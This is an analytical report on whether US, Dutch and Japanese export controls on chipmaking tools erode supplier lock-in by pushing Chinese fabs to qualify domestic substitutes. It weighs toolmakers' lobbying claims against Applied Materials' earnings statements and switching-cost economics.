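# Whether export controls on chipmaking tools weaken supplier lock-in by forcing Chinese fabs to qualify substitutes

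## Tool qualification, supplier lock-in and the export rules

Export controls on chipmaking tools require a company to get a government licence before shipping certain machines, parts or services to certain buyers. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan, home to most of the world's leading toolmakers, use them to slow China's production of advanced chips, especially chips for artificial intelligence (AI). A chip factory, or fab, seldom changes the supplier of a machine once that machine is used in production, because the change is slow and can spoil output. This lock-in, as economists call it, has long protected the toolmakers from competition.

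US toolmakers argue that export controls are destroying supplier lock-in. A Chinese fab that cannot buy an American machine, or fears that it soon won't be able to, has a reason to take on the work of qualifying a Chinese one, and may never switch back. The toolmakers would profit from looser rules, so their argument needs checking, though it shouldn't be dismissed for that reason. Checking it requires knowing what qualification involves and exactly what the rules forbid.

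### The tools

A wafer, the thin silicon disk from which chips are cut, goes through hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines. According to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an overview by the think tank IAPS, tools account for 70 to 80 per cent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab. Many machines sell for $5–10 million. The most expensive, used for extreme ultraviolet lithography, cost nearly $400 million.

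| Tool | What a fab does with it | Main suppliers outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon, Canon (Japan) |
| Deposition | Lays down thin films of metal or insulator | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Etch | Cuts the pattern into the films by removing exposed material | Lam Research, Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
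| Implantation | Shoots charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts | Applied Materials, Axcelis (US); Sumitomo Heavy Industries (Japan) |
| Polishing | Grinds the surface flat before the next layer | Applied Materials (US); Ebara (Japan) |
| Cleaning | Washes off particles and residue between steps | Screen, Tokyo Electron (Japan); Lam Research (US) |
| Inspection | Looks for defects and measures what the other tools have made | KLA, Applied Materials (US); Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) |

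Every row includes a supplier based outside the United States and China. A fab that loses its American supplier can therefore buy from a third country, such as Japan, instead of from China, so a lost American sale is not by itself evidence of a Chinese gain.

### Why a fab keeps the tool it has

For each step, the fab keeps a process of record, which is the fixed recipe and specific tool model it has approved. An etch recipe sets the gases, pressure, electrical power, temperature and time. Those settings do not carry over to another company's machine, because its chamber has a different shape and heats differently. To qualify the new machine, the fab's engineers have to find new settings, then show through tests and trial production that the wafers come out as well as before. TrendForce, a market research firm, notes in *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026)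 that a replacement tool must pass reliability, yield and mass-production checks, so its delivery does little to show that the fab can use it in production.

Qualification takes up engineers' time and test wafers, and the test wafers occupy machines that could be making chips for sale. The greater danger is to yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a line has 500 steps and each spoils one chip in a thousand, so that about 60.6 per cent of the chips work. If a new etcher takes over one step and spoils one chip in fifty there, the yield drops to about 59.5 per cent. On a line that runs 40,000 wafers a month, that is equivalent to losing the output of some 750 wafers. At $3,000 a wafer, the fab loses more than $2 million a month, which a discount on a few machines would not cover for long. A flaw from an early step may also go unnoticed until the finished chips are tested weeks later,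 after thousands more wafers have gone through the same step.

Sometimes the fab's customers must also approve the change. A carmaker's chip supplier, for example, may have to announce a process change, send new samples and wait for approval.

Qualifying a new etch or deposition tool on an advanced line reportedly takes 18 to 24 months. The switching cost is everything the fab spends or loses by changing tools, beyond the price of the new tool. Lock-in holds as long as this cost exceeds what the fab would gain by changing. In ordinary times the gain is small, because the new tool is only somewhat cheaper or better.

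An export control can change this comparison in two ways. If the government refuses the licence, the fab must choose between the new tool and an idle line. If the old tool is still legal but may not be next year, qualifying a substitute also protects the fab against losing access to the old one. In either case, qualifying the Chinese tool can become worthwhile even if the tool itself has not improved.

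Once a fab has approved a Chinese tool, that tool becomes part of the process of record, and the same switching cost that protected the American supplier now protects the Chinese one. But the fab may keep both models approved for the same step, or may still have the old recipe on file. Going back to the American tool would then cost far less than the first switch did, at least until the fab moves to a process for which that tool was never approved.

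### What the American rules stop

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the American rules. It started from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which more than forty states agree on common lists of sensitive goods. IAPS points out that the arrangement offers little room for new controls because it works by consensus and Russia is a member. Since 2019 the US government has written its own rules and persuaded allies one at a time.

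**New tools for advanced fabs.** The first big step came in 2019, when the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales to China of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. In October 2022 BIS added controls on a list of other tools essential to advanced chips. It also added an end-use control, which covers tools not on any special list if they are going to a fab that makes such chips. *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, in Tom's Hardware, puts the dividing lines at about 16/14 nanometres for logic chips, 18 nanometres for working memory (DRAM) and 128 layers for storage memory (NAND). Fabs on the older side of those lines, which the industry calls mature, could still buy most American tools.

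BIS widened the list in October 2023 with *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which also extended US control over foreign machines. A foreign machine normally falls under US rules only if American content exceeds a set share of its value, but the Bureau set that share at zero for one class of lithography machine. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued that December, added further tools. It also extended US jurisdiction to certain tools that foreign companies make with US technology or software, or that contain chips that could not have been made without them. It exempted shipments from Japan and the Netherlands because those countries run their own controls. The exemption left the two most important groups of third-country suppliers regulated largely by their own governments.

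**Sales to listed companies.** Exporters need a licence to send any item to an organisation on the Entity List. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was added in December 2020. BIS said it would presume denial for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and would judge other applications case by case. SMIC therefore kept buying American tools for its older lines, under licence. Yangtze Memory (YMTC), the leading Chinese maker of NAND, was added in December 2022.

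Export restrictions once applied only to the legal entity named on the list, so a sister company could buy what the listed one could not. IAPS describes large networks of affiliates through which Huawei, the telecoms and chip group, obtained older but capable ASML lithography machines. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 automatically extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities. About six weeks later, on 10 November 2025, BIS suspended the rule for a year during a trade truce with Beijing. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. As of December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed group may therefore be able to buy an American etcher, but it has no assurance that it can buy spare parts in February. If fear of a cut-off is enough to make fabs qualify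 substitutes, as the toolmakers say, the effect should be visible at these subsidiaries.

**Parts for Chinese toolmakers.** A Chinese etcher may contain American valves, power supplies or control electronics. The October 2022 rule required licences for items that help to develop or produce chipmaking tools in China. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed 140 organisations, including the toolmakers Naura and Piotech. It said many of the listings were meant to "impair their ability to produce SME [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] and related items". These controls on parts make substitutes harder to build, even as the controls on finished tools give Chinese fabs a reason to want them. The net effect on qualification could go either way and may differ by type of tool.

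**Service by US persons.** Tools need calibration, spare parts, software updates and visits from the maker's engineers for as long as they run. TrendForce reports that ASML earned €2.76 billion of its €9.33 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026 from servicing and upgrading installed machines. Since October 2022, a "US person", meaning an American citizen, resident or company, has needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even when no American goods are involved. BIS narrowed this rule a year later so that Americans could keep working for companies headquartered in the United States or close allies. Unlike a sales ban, a service ban lowers the value of the tools already running in the fab, which are much of what ties the fab to its supplier.

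Commenters on the 2022 rule told BIS that unilateral controls encourage foreign companies to "design out" American products. BIS replied that it had adopted licensing policies that take account of how replaceable an item is. It thereby conceded that controls can encourage substitution, but left open how large the effect is.

### Where the Dutch and Japanese rules are looser

The Dutch controls concern mainly lithography. EUV machines may not be exported to China. Since September 2023 the more advanced immersion machines, the generation before EUV, have needed a Dutch licence, and a year later the Dutch government took over the licensing of two somewhat older models. China can still buy certain immersion machines for mature production. Japan has required licences since July 2023 for 23 categories of equipment across lithography, etch, deposition, cleaning and inspection. Its rules formally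 apply to all destinations.

Japan's control list looks about as wide as the American one, and the two countries differ mostly in the rules that accompany their lists. TrendForce finds that the three countries differ in their equipment lists, their definitions of restricted end users and their rules on maintenance, and that American suppliers generally face the stricter terms. One commenter on the 2022 rule said that no ally had told its own citizens to stay away from advanced chip production in China. A Japanese supplier can therefore sell a tool that is on no control list to a Chinese customer that an American competitor may not supply, and Japanese engineers can maintain it.

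When a rule targets a particular facility, a Chinese group can also get around it by buying the machine for an unlisted mature fab and then, as TrendForce describes, adjusting its use internally. The sale appears in the figures as mature-node business.

This looseness gives the lock-in argument mixed support. It supports the American companies' complaint that they lose customers, but it also suggests that some of those customers went to Tokyo Electron. If so, Chinese toolmakers gained nothing from the control in those cases, and US allies kept whatever hold the supplier has.

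### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill before Congress, would close most of these gaps. Its House (H.R. 8170) and Senate (S. 4281) versions both date from April 2026. According to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the office of its House sponsor, the bill as introduced barred sales of immersion lithography and cryogenic etch tools to anywhere in China, for older chips as well as advanced ones. It also treated all fabs of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, YMTC and the memory maker CXMT as restricted.

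The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) gives allies 150 days to adopt controls with the same practical effect. If a country does not, the Commerce Department must extend American jurisdiction to its tools, for instance through the US components inside them. Chinese toolmakers count as restricted facilities. Servicing includes remote help, training and "process adjustments". It needs a licence, which the department is to refuse. Fabs in China that foreign companies already own are exempt from the countrywide ban.

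After industry protests, the House sponsors softened their text. The revision dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etch tools and the presumption that service licences would be denied, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tom's Hardware in *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*. The House version, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), allows 240 days for diplomacy and expires after five years. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended it again and approved it 36 to 8 on 22 April (BillTrack50).

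Unusually, the bill defines in law what counts as a substitute. Apart from a fixed minimum list, the Senate text covers a tool only if China and the other "countries of concern" do not make it with comparable capabilities and in sufficient volume, defined as 75 per cent of their own demand. Capabilities are comparable if advanced chipmakers outside those countries "would be indifferent about using, or would prefer to use" the Chinese tool over the market leader's. This test is a reasonable measure of quality, but it measures Chinese dependence poorly because a Chinese fab that cannot get the leader's machine may approve one that no Korean or Taiwanese fab would consider. The law could therefore still treat a tool as a chokepoint after Chinese fabs had learned to do without it.

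The Act is not in force. In July its backers moved to attach it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the Act at a meeting of European trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described his support as the last sign-off needed and reported that the negotiated version keeps the 150 days and requires permission for servicing rather than banning it. But by 8 December Senator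 Ruben Gallego was saying that the bill was too broad and might miss the defence package, as IO+ reported in *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), and the Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to argue against it.

If the Act passes, Japanese and Dutch tools would come under the same restrictions, and Chinese fabs would have fewer substitutes to choose from outside China.

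### The claim in testable form

The toolmakers' argument depends on whether the controls caused Chinese fabs to qualify substitutes they would not otherwise have qualified, and whether those qualifications last.

Testing whether the controls caused Chinese fabs to switch requires estimating what they would have bought without them. China had localisation targets before 2022, and its fabs were expanding fast and had other reasons to buy at home. A count of Chinese tools in those fabs cannot separate these causes. Better evidence would be a difference in adoption between tools that the controls cover and tools that they do not, or between fabs that lost access and fabs that kept it. The cause is harder to identify at mature-node fabs, because most could still buy American tools. If they switched, they did so because they feared losing access, because of policy, or because the Chinese machine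 was a good buy, and only the first of these is clearly an effect of the controls.

At 18 to 24 months per tool, an advanced fab that began qualifying a substitute in October 2022 would have finished between April and October 2024. One that began after the December 2024 rule would finish between June and December 2026. Sales data from 2023 are therefore too early to show much about qualified tools on advanced lines, and may reflect stockpiling instead.

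The second half is even harder to test, because most of the controls are still in place. A fab that uses a Chinese etcher while the American one is forbidden doesn't show which it prefers. Only a fab that can legally buy the American tool again, and still has the old recipe, can show whether the switch is permanent.

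## What US toolmakers tell regulators and investors

American toolmakers and their trade groups make the lock-in argument mainly in written comments to BIS. The toolmakers also report on their Chinese business to shareholders every quarter. They have reason to stress their losses in China when they want looser rules and to play them down when they want a higher share price, so each account is a useful check on the other.

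### The case put to regulators

The fullest version comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which speaks for the whole US chip industry and not just for toolmakers. In January 2024 it filed comments on the rule that BIS had issued three months earlier. Together with what the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) had written about the October 2022 rule, they amount to five premises:

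1. Buyers who fear future US rules avoid American products, including products that no rule covers.
2. Controls on only the most advanced tools leave Chinese toolmakers a small market, while broader controls enlarge it until heavy investment pays.
3. When American companies may not service the tools they have installed, even mature-node fabs replace those tools with Chinese ones.
4. Where allied governments restrict less, foreign suppliers take the orders that American companies must refuse.
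5. Lost sales shrink American research budgets and swell those of rivals, so the United States eventually loses the technical lead that made the controls possible.

The list omits the claim that matters most for lock-in, that a fab which has switched will not switch back. The association comes closest to making it in a 2024 complaint about uneven licensing. It wrote that if BIS licenses one company's product and not its competitor's, the competitor suffers badly, because "second sourcing" is "difficult and expensive, and therefore rarely occurs". The passage is about chips built into finished goods, but the same logic applies to tools in a fab. It is also in tension with the first premise. If a second source is so expensive that buyers rarely want one, mild unease about American rules will not make them look for one. The distinction in the 2023 comments between items that "can be replaced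 overnight" and others that would take many years partly resolves this, but the comments don't specify which group etchers belong to.

Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich (2024) thought China's move away from American tools was "unlikely to reverse entirely" even if Washington relaxed its rules. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, their report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on press reports, company results and interviews with people in the industry. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, an American maker of inspection tools, funded the work.

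### How broad controls could enlarge a rival's market

The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that a wider ban changes a would-be competitor's incentives to invest. When controls cover only the cutting edge, it said, the competitor sells to the cheaper part of its home market and invests modestly. The competitor may try to work its way up, but the cutting edge keeps moving, so the gap can last as long as the technology advances.

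Suppose a Chinese company must spend $300 million to develop an etcher and earns $1 million on each one it sells. If only a few advanced fabs have lost access to the American machine and they need 100 etchers in total, the project loses $200 million. If mature fabs also need a replacement and total demand rises to 600, the project makes $300 million.

This standard fixed-cost argument is probably right about private investors, but Chinese toolmakers also have state funding. Reinsch and colleagues cite a $47.5 billion third phase of the national chip fund, and a government willing to pay for the etcher anyway doesn't need 600 orders first. But it can't easily buy production experience. A subsidised tool still has to process wafers in working fabs before anyone will trust it, so the number of fabs willing to try it matters even when the state pays for all of its development.

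A second problem with the market-size premise is that it depends heavily on the premise about avoidance. Under the 2022 and 2023 rules, most mature fabs could still buy most American tools, so by the association's own reasoning, these controls should have given Chinese toolmakers only a modest boost. To explain a large boost, the association has to add that fear of later rules also drove mature fabs away from American tools.

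### Avoidance of American products

The Semiconductor Industry Association made its strongest statement on the avoidance of American technology in January 2023, when it wrote that the psychological impact of the rules "may far exceed the direct regulatory impact". It counted nine rules under which a product made abroad could fall under US jurisdiction because American technology had helped to make it. A foreign manufacturer may have to find out whether equipment it bought years ago came from such technology, and dropping the American component can be cheaper than investigating.

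That account is believable, but it is mostly about toolmakers choosing components, and fab lock-in weakens only if the fab drops an American tool. If a Japanese toolmaker removes the American valves from its etcher, an American valve company loses a customer, but the fab keeps using the same etcher. One person in the industry told Reinsch and colleagues that a Japanese toolmaker was doing this and advertising its machines as outside US control.

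Interviewees for the CSIS report said Chinese fabs were choosing third-country suppliers even for tools the US rules didn't cover. The report's clearest illustration comes from an investor in Yangtze Memory (YMTC), who told the *Financial Times* in April 2024 that the company uses Chinese equipment if it can, then looks to countries other than the United States, and failing that develops the tool with a supplier. But YMTC had by then been on the Entity List for sixteen months, so its order of preference shows what a fab does after losing its American suppliers and is weak evidence of what a fab does when it only worries about losing them.

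Some companies also told CSIS that Chinese officials were requiring fabs to buy most of their equipment from a "white list" of domestic suppliers, and that meeting these targets could take priority over yield. If so, some fabs are switching because they were ordered to, and would have reason to switch even if their American suppliers were reliable. Reinsch and colleagues respond that the controls led to the orders. They write that Beijing had wanted American technology out of its chip industry for decades, but that fabs had often ignored the policy until Washington gave them a reason to follow it.

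They date the turn to April 2018, when the first Trump administration imposed sanctions and export controls on the telecoms company ZTE. They say the October 2022 rules sent the effort "into overdrive". This supports the broad claim that American restrictions damage trust in American suppliers. It also means that repealing only the tool controls would leave part of the cause in place.

### Service to tools already in the fab

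Of the five premises, the one about service would weaken lock-in most directly, because a fab has to qualify another etcher if nobody may repair its American one. The Semiconductor Industry Association wrote in 2024 that the limits on service were already "forcing Chinese legacy chip producers", which the rules were not meant to hit, to replace Western tools with "good enough" domestic ones.

The association didn't name any fabs or give a number of machines. The US ban on American personnel applies to advanced production, so a fab that makes only mature chips should still get repairs unless its owner is on the Entity List or the fab also makes chips that the rules cover. Some fabs in the mature sector, including SMIC's, fall under these exceptions, but others don't. The only statistic the association gave alongside its claim was the share of Chinese foundries' equipment tenders that local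 suppliers won between January and August 2023. Tenders cover machines for new production lines as well as replacements, and a fab may choose a Chinese machine for a new line while its American machines keep running on old lines.

US toolmakers could settle the matter by counting the American tools that fabs retired before the end of their normal working life, since the toolmakers know which machines they have stopped servicing.

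### Orders that go to Japan and the Netherlands

The association's complaint about foreign suppliers is easier to confirm, because it follows from the looser Dutch and Japanese rules. The association adds that suppliers from South Korea, Taiwan and Israel may also sell unlisted tools to advanced Chinese fabs and maintain them there. BIS tried to narrow the gap by promising to presume approval of a licence when the applicant shows that a foreign tool can do the same job. The Semiconductor Industry Association replied that the foreign supplier needs no licence, that many companies have waited years for theirs, and that American firms must prepare thousands of applications.

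Several American toolmakers told Reinsch and colleagues that they had rapidly lost market share in Chinese fabs to third-country suppliers after the export controls took effect. Reinsch and colleagues also cite a New York Federal Reserve study that is consistent with these accounts.

The association asked BIS to get allies to adopt the same product list, exceptions, licensing policy and end-user controls, along with a "no undercut" rule under which no country would license a sale that another had refused. This makes good sense for an American company competing with Tokyo Electron, but it does nothing to preserve lock-in against Chinese toolmakers and may well weaken it. A fab that can buy neither American nor Japanese etchers has only Chinese machines to choose from, and by the association's own premise about market size, Chinese toolmakers then have more reason to invest. The industry's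 preferred remedy for lost orders would therefore worsen the other problem it warns about. Narrower American controls, which the association also requests, would not have this drawback.

In October 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) submitted comments on the Affiliates Rule that dealt mostly with the burden of compliance but also raised foreign competition. It estimated that by covering affiliates of listed companies, the rule would add thousands and possibly tens of thousands of firms to those that exporters need a licence to supply. It said foreign competitors would "backfill" the orders, and foreign manufacturers would drop American suppliers to avoid checking who owns each customer. Its members already had licence applications worth billions of dollars awaiting a decision.

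The association was writing about every kind of chip product, many of which face few or no controls and are easy to buy elsewhere. Its prediction about a standard component may not hold for a deposition tool that takes a year or more to qualify. BIS suspended the rule twelve days after the association filed, so there was almost no time to test the prediction.

### Which tools the industry calls exposed

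Reinsch and colleagues say four types of tool are under significant threat: deposition, etch, process control (inspection and measuring machines) and testing (checking whether chips work electrically). They reason that chokepoints are harder to establish for these tools than for lithography because more companies can make the machines.

The four types face different competitors. In etch and deposition, the report identifies Chinese companies winning business, chiefly Naura and AMEC. In process control, it cites a *South China Morning Post* article that lists inspection and measurement among the exceptions to China's progress, along with lithography and ion implantation. It also classes advanced measuring tools with lithography as a better chokepoint than the rest. An American maker of inspection tools may still lose orders to Japanese, German or Israeli rivals, but the report gives little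 reason to think that Chinese fabs were qualifying domestic replacements in 2024. In testing, the report describes Chinese capabilities as historically limited, and the leading foreign competitors are Japanese.

The funders' products overlap with this list. Applied Materials sells deposition, etch and process-control tools, and Onto sells process-control tools. This overlap is a reason to want separate evidence for each tool before treating all four as cases of lost lock-in. The list could still be right, since American companies can only lose share where they have it.

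### What Applied Materials tells shareholders

Gary Dickerson, chief executive of Applied Materials, the largest US toolmaker, said in the prepared remarks for the company's *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that several rule changes over the previous year had reduced the part of the Chinese market open to it. Where it could still operate, he said, "we are competing well and maintaining market share". Brice Hill, the chief financial officer, said the restrictions had an impact equivalent to about 10 per cent of the Chinese market in fiscal 2024 and more than double that in fiscal 2025.

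Both statements can be true while Applied loses ground in China as a whole. Suppose the company wins 20 per cent of the spending it may legally compete for. If the closed part of the market grows from 10 to 20 per cent, its share of all Chinese spending on tools falls from 18 to 16 per cent, even though no customer that was free to choose has left. Hill's figures do not show whether Chinese or Japanese companies fill the closed part.

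This largely reconciles Applied's remarks with the premise about foreign rivals, but not with the premise about avoidance. By November 2025, Chinese fabs had had three years to act on any fear of future rules. If that fear were driving them away from American tools they could legally buy, Applied's share of that part of the market should have been falling, but Dickerson said it was holding.

Dickerson's statement is the most direct company evidence on avoidance in either set of documents, and it counts against a large effect. The premise could still hold. He gave no number for the share, and a gain in some other product can offset a loss in etch and keep the total steady. Fabs that expect a cut-off may also stock up on American machines while they qualify Chinese ones, which would keep the share up for a time.

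Dickerson also described lock-in as an asset for Applied's worldwide business. He said he was confident that the company would extend its lead as advanced production grew because of its "process-tool-of-record positions", the steps for which customers have approved its machines. He was in effect telling investors that a qualified tool brings in sales for years.

China's share of Applied's revenue fell from a peak of 45 per cent in the first quarter of fiscal 2024 to 29 per cent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, a level Hill called in line with the longer-term average. Because the peak was unusual, the drop is poor evidence that customers have left.

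China's share of Applied Materials' revenue fell again the next year, but this time because sales elsewhere grew, largely on demand for AI chips. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Materials Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the share dropped from 35 to 28 per cent in the fiscal third quarter, while total revenue grew 24.8 per cent to $9.12 billion. Chinese revenue barely changed, at roughly $2.55 billion in that quarter of both years.

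The latest forecast is also consistent with rising sales to China. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Applied Materials Says Chip Demand Remains “Much Higher Than Supply”* that Hill expects China to make up probably less than 25 per cent of the business in 2027, while Dickerson expects worldwide spending on chipmaking tools to rise by more than 30 per cent. If Applied's revenue grew by 30 per cent and China's share fell from 28 to 24 per cent, its Chinese sales would still rise by about 11 per cent.

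The association predicted that the controls would hurt research budgets. Applied nevertheless raised its research spending by 10 per cent in fiscal 2025 and reported record revenue, although the closed part of the Chinese market more than doubled that year. The association can fairly reply that spending would have risen faster with full access to China, and it quotes a Commerce Department assessment that controls "may reduce" the money available for research. But the harm has so far been a smaller increase rather than a cut. That could change if the AI boom ended while the controls stayed.

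### How far to trust interested witnesses

Toolmakers are the best-placed witnesses to substitution because they see things that outsiders cannot. Their sales staff know which tenders a fab invited them to and often who won, and their engineers see which machines are installed next to their own. Toolmakers gain from looser rules, but that is not a good reason to ignore their evidence.

The companies' testimony is hard to check because Reinsch and colleagues attribute their central claims to "multiple", "several" or "some" companies, without names, tool models or figures for the share lost. Readers can't tell whether the two funders were among these companies. The authors acknowledge that too little public data exists to estimate how far design-out has gone, and that companies hesitate to discuss it because of how investors might react.

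That hesitation weakens both accounts, because it means that silence on an earnings call doesn't prove a company has lost nothing, and that Dickerson had a motive to sound confident. But investors can sue over a materially misleading statement, while a speaker risks nothing by exaggerating in private to a sympathetic researcher. The earnings call therefore deserves more weight where it and the lobbying disagree about the present, though neither is much use as a forecast.

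The companies' statements to regulators and investors are more reliable where they agree. Both describe a growing part of the Chinese market that the companies are not allowed to serve, and Hill's figure for its size is specific enough to be useful.

Toolmakers could lose share in China even as their sales there rose, as Reinsch and colleagues point out, because Chinese fabs were buying more of everything. But the rising sales do show that Chinese fabs were far from a complete break with foreign suppliers. The House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that the share of worldwide revenue coming from Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled between 2022 and 2024 at each toolmaker it examined. If any fabs were under orders to buy from a white list, state-owned ones should have been, yet they became more important to foreign toolmakers while the industry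 was warning of design-out.

The CSIS report's own argument creates a problem for its position on policy. If Chinese fabs would return to American suppliers once the rules were relaxed, the damage is temporary and relaxing them would bring real gains. If they would not, there is a strong case against adding new controls but a weak one for lifting old ones, because the customers are gone either way. Reinsch and colleagues lean towards the second view and doubt that a rollback would restore trust in American suppliers.

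They also propose replacing anecdotes with data by having the Commerce Department survey US toolmakers. The survey would ask what share of Chinese tenders they win against Chinese and third-country competitors, and how far fabs are replacing American tools for both mature and advanced chips. Companies have worried about confidentiality in earlier surveys of this kind, but they have a good reason to answer this one if their losses are as large as they tell BIS.

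## The economics of switching when supply may be cut off

Applied Materials reports a steady share of the Chinese sales it is still allowed to compete for, while the Semiconductor Industry Association warns that fear of future rules is driving Chinese fabs away. Economic theory offers a way to work out how much fear would make a fab switch suppliers, and whether it would switch back once the fear passed.

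### Lock-in and entry in ordinary markets

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) describes a switching cost as an investment specific to the current seller that the buyer would have to duplicate for a new one. An etch recipe fits this description well. Dependence on the original supplier for parts and repairs also fits, and Klemperer treats it as another source of switching costs.

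Farrell and Klemperer (2007) point out in their survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*, that lock-in also lets a seller charge existing customers more than it could charge new ones. Sellers anticipate this, so they compete hard for the first sale, often with discounts that they recoup later. A toolmaker recoups them through spare parts, upgrades and repeat orders.

Klemperer (1987), in *Entry Deterrence in Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, identified two opposite obstacles that newcomers normally face in markets where switching suppliers is costly. An established firm with many locked-in customers leaves few for the entrant, while one with few has less to lose from a price war and will fight harder. Unlike an ordinary subsidy to the entrant, a ban on sales removes both obstacles, because it frees the established firm's customers and stops the firm from cutting prices to win them back.

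Growth helps entrants too. In *Multiperiod Competition with Switching Costs*, Beggs and Klemperer modelled two competing firms in a market where new customers arrive and some old ones leave in every period. Switching costs made this market more attractive to an entrant, even though many buyers were already locked in to the established firm. This is because a firm that charges everyone the same price is tempted to keep it high for its locked-in customers, which lets an entrant undercut it among the new ones.

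China has been building fabs quickly, so on this reasoning Chinese toolmakers should have gained some share even without US export controls. The effect is probably weaker for chip tools than in the model, because toolmakers negotiate prices with each customer. Chipmakers also often copy an approved recipe, tools included, into their next fab, so a new fab is not really a new customer.

### When preparing for a cut-off pays

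A simple rule covers the fab's decision. It should qualify and buy the domestic tool if

price saving + (chance of cut-off × loss if unprepared) > qualification cost + yield loss.

The "loss if unprepared" is the extra damage to the fab if it loses its foreign supplier before approving a substitute. When the chance of a cut-off is close to zero, the bracketed term drops out, leaving only the ordinary comparison of price and switching cost.

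An imaginary fab needs ten etchers and compares a domestic supplier with a foreign one over five years. All the figures are illustrative. The domestic machines would cost $10 million less to buy, but qualifying them would cost $20 million and their poorer yield another $15 million, so switching would lose the fab $25 million. If being cut off unprepared would cost $200 million, a 12.5 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of $25 million. The fab should switch if the chance is higher than that.

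| Situation, for ten tools ($ million) | Price saving | Expected cut-off loss avoided | Qualification cost | Yield loss | Net gain from the domestic tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of a cut-off | 10 | 0 | 20 | 15 | −25 |
| 12.5 per cent risk | 10 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Ban lifted, domestic tool improved | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Ban lifted, domestic tool no better | 10 | 0 | 0 | 15 | −5 |

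One chance in eight over five years is a low risk, and a Chinese fab that had watched Washington extend its rules in 2022, 2023 and 2024 could easily have put it higher. A government's threat can also change behaviour without being carried out. *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) reports that when Japan announced possible controls on three chipmaking inputs in 2019 but restricted nothing in practice, Korean chipmakers still responded, and very differently for each input.

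The 12.5 per cent threshold depends heavily on the size of the order. Qualification costs about the same whether the fab buys ten tools or forty, while the other amounts grow with the number of tools. In this example the break-even chance for an order of *n* tools is 1/*n* + 0.025. The first term comes from the qualification cost, and the second from each domestic tool still being half a million dollars worse after its discount. An order of forty tools lowers the threshold to 5 per cent. Large, expanding fabs should therefore qualify domestic tools first, and a small fab that needs two or three may never find it worthwhile.

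The time needed to qualify a substitute, however, raises the break-even chance of a cut-off. If qualification takes two years and a cut-off is equally likely at any point in the five-year period, 40 per cent of cut-offs would come before the substitute was ready. Preparing would then save the fab $120 million on average instead of $200 million, and the break-even chance for ten tools would rise to about 21 per cent. A stock of American machines and spare parts can cover part of the two-year wait.

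Third-country suppliers raise the threshold further. If a Japanese company could fill the gap within months, being caught unprepared might cost the fab $80 million, and qualifying the Chinese tool would be worthwhile only if the fab had at least a 31 per cent chance of losing its American supplier. The MATCH Act would cut off the Japanese alternative and so lower the threshold again.

A fab may also switch for reasons other than fear of a supply cutoff. A $25 million subsidy for buying the ten domestic etchers would have the same effect as the 12.5 per cent risk. A better domestic tool or a larger order would also make switching more attractive.

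### What remains after the ban

Suppose the US government lifts the ban, and a fab that believes it will stay lifted needs ten more etchers. The $20 million the fab spent on qualification is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover, so it doesn't affect the comparison, but the yield loss recurs with every domestic machine the fab adds.

If production has cut the yield loss to $5 million, the domestic tools are the better purchase by $5 million and the fab keeps buying them. If the loss is still $15 million, the American tools are better by $5 million, less any cost of requalifying them. The ban has thus given a locked-in buyer a choice of suppliers, which depends mostly on the remaining performance gap.

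This result is too weak to support the toolmakers' argument. In the example, the ban leads the fab to qualify the domestic toolmaker's machine, but the toolmaker keeps the fab as a customer only if its machine has become nearly as good as the American one.

A temporary ban can have a lasting effect even if the domestic tool never improves. The economist Avinash Dixit set out the logic in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). A firm that must sink money to enter a market waits until prices are well above its running costs. Once in, it stays until prices fall well below them. Between those two prices it keeps doing what it did before, so a brief shock that pushes prices past either one can change the firm's behaviour long after the shock ends. Economists call this hysteresis. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a working paper from the same year, shows that the range of prices in which the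 firm neither enters nor leaves tends to widen as sunk costs grow.

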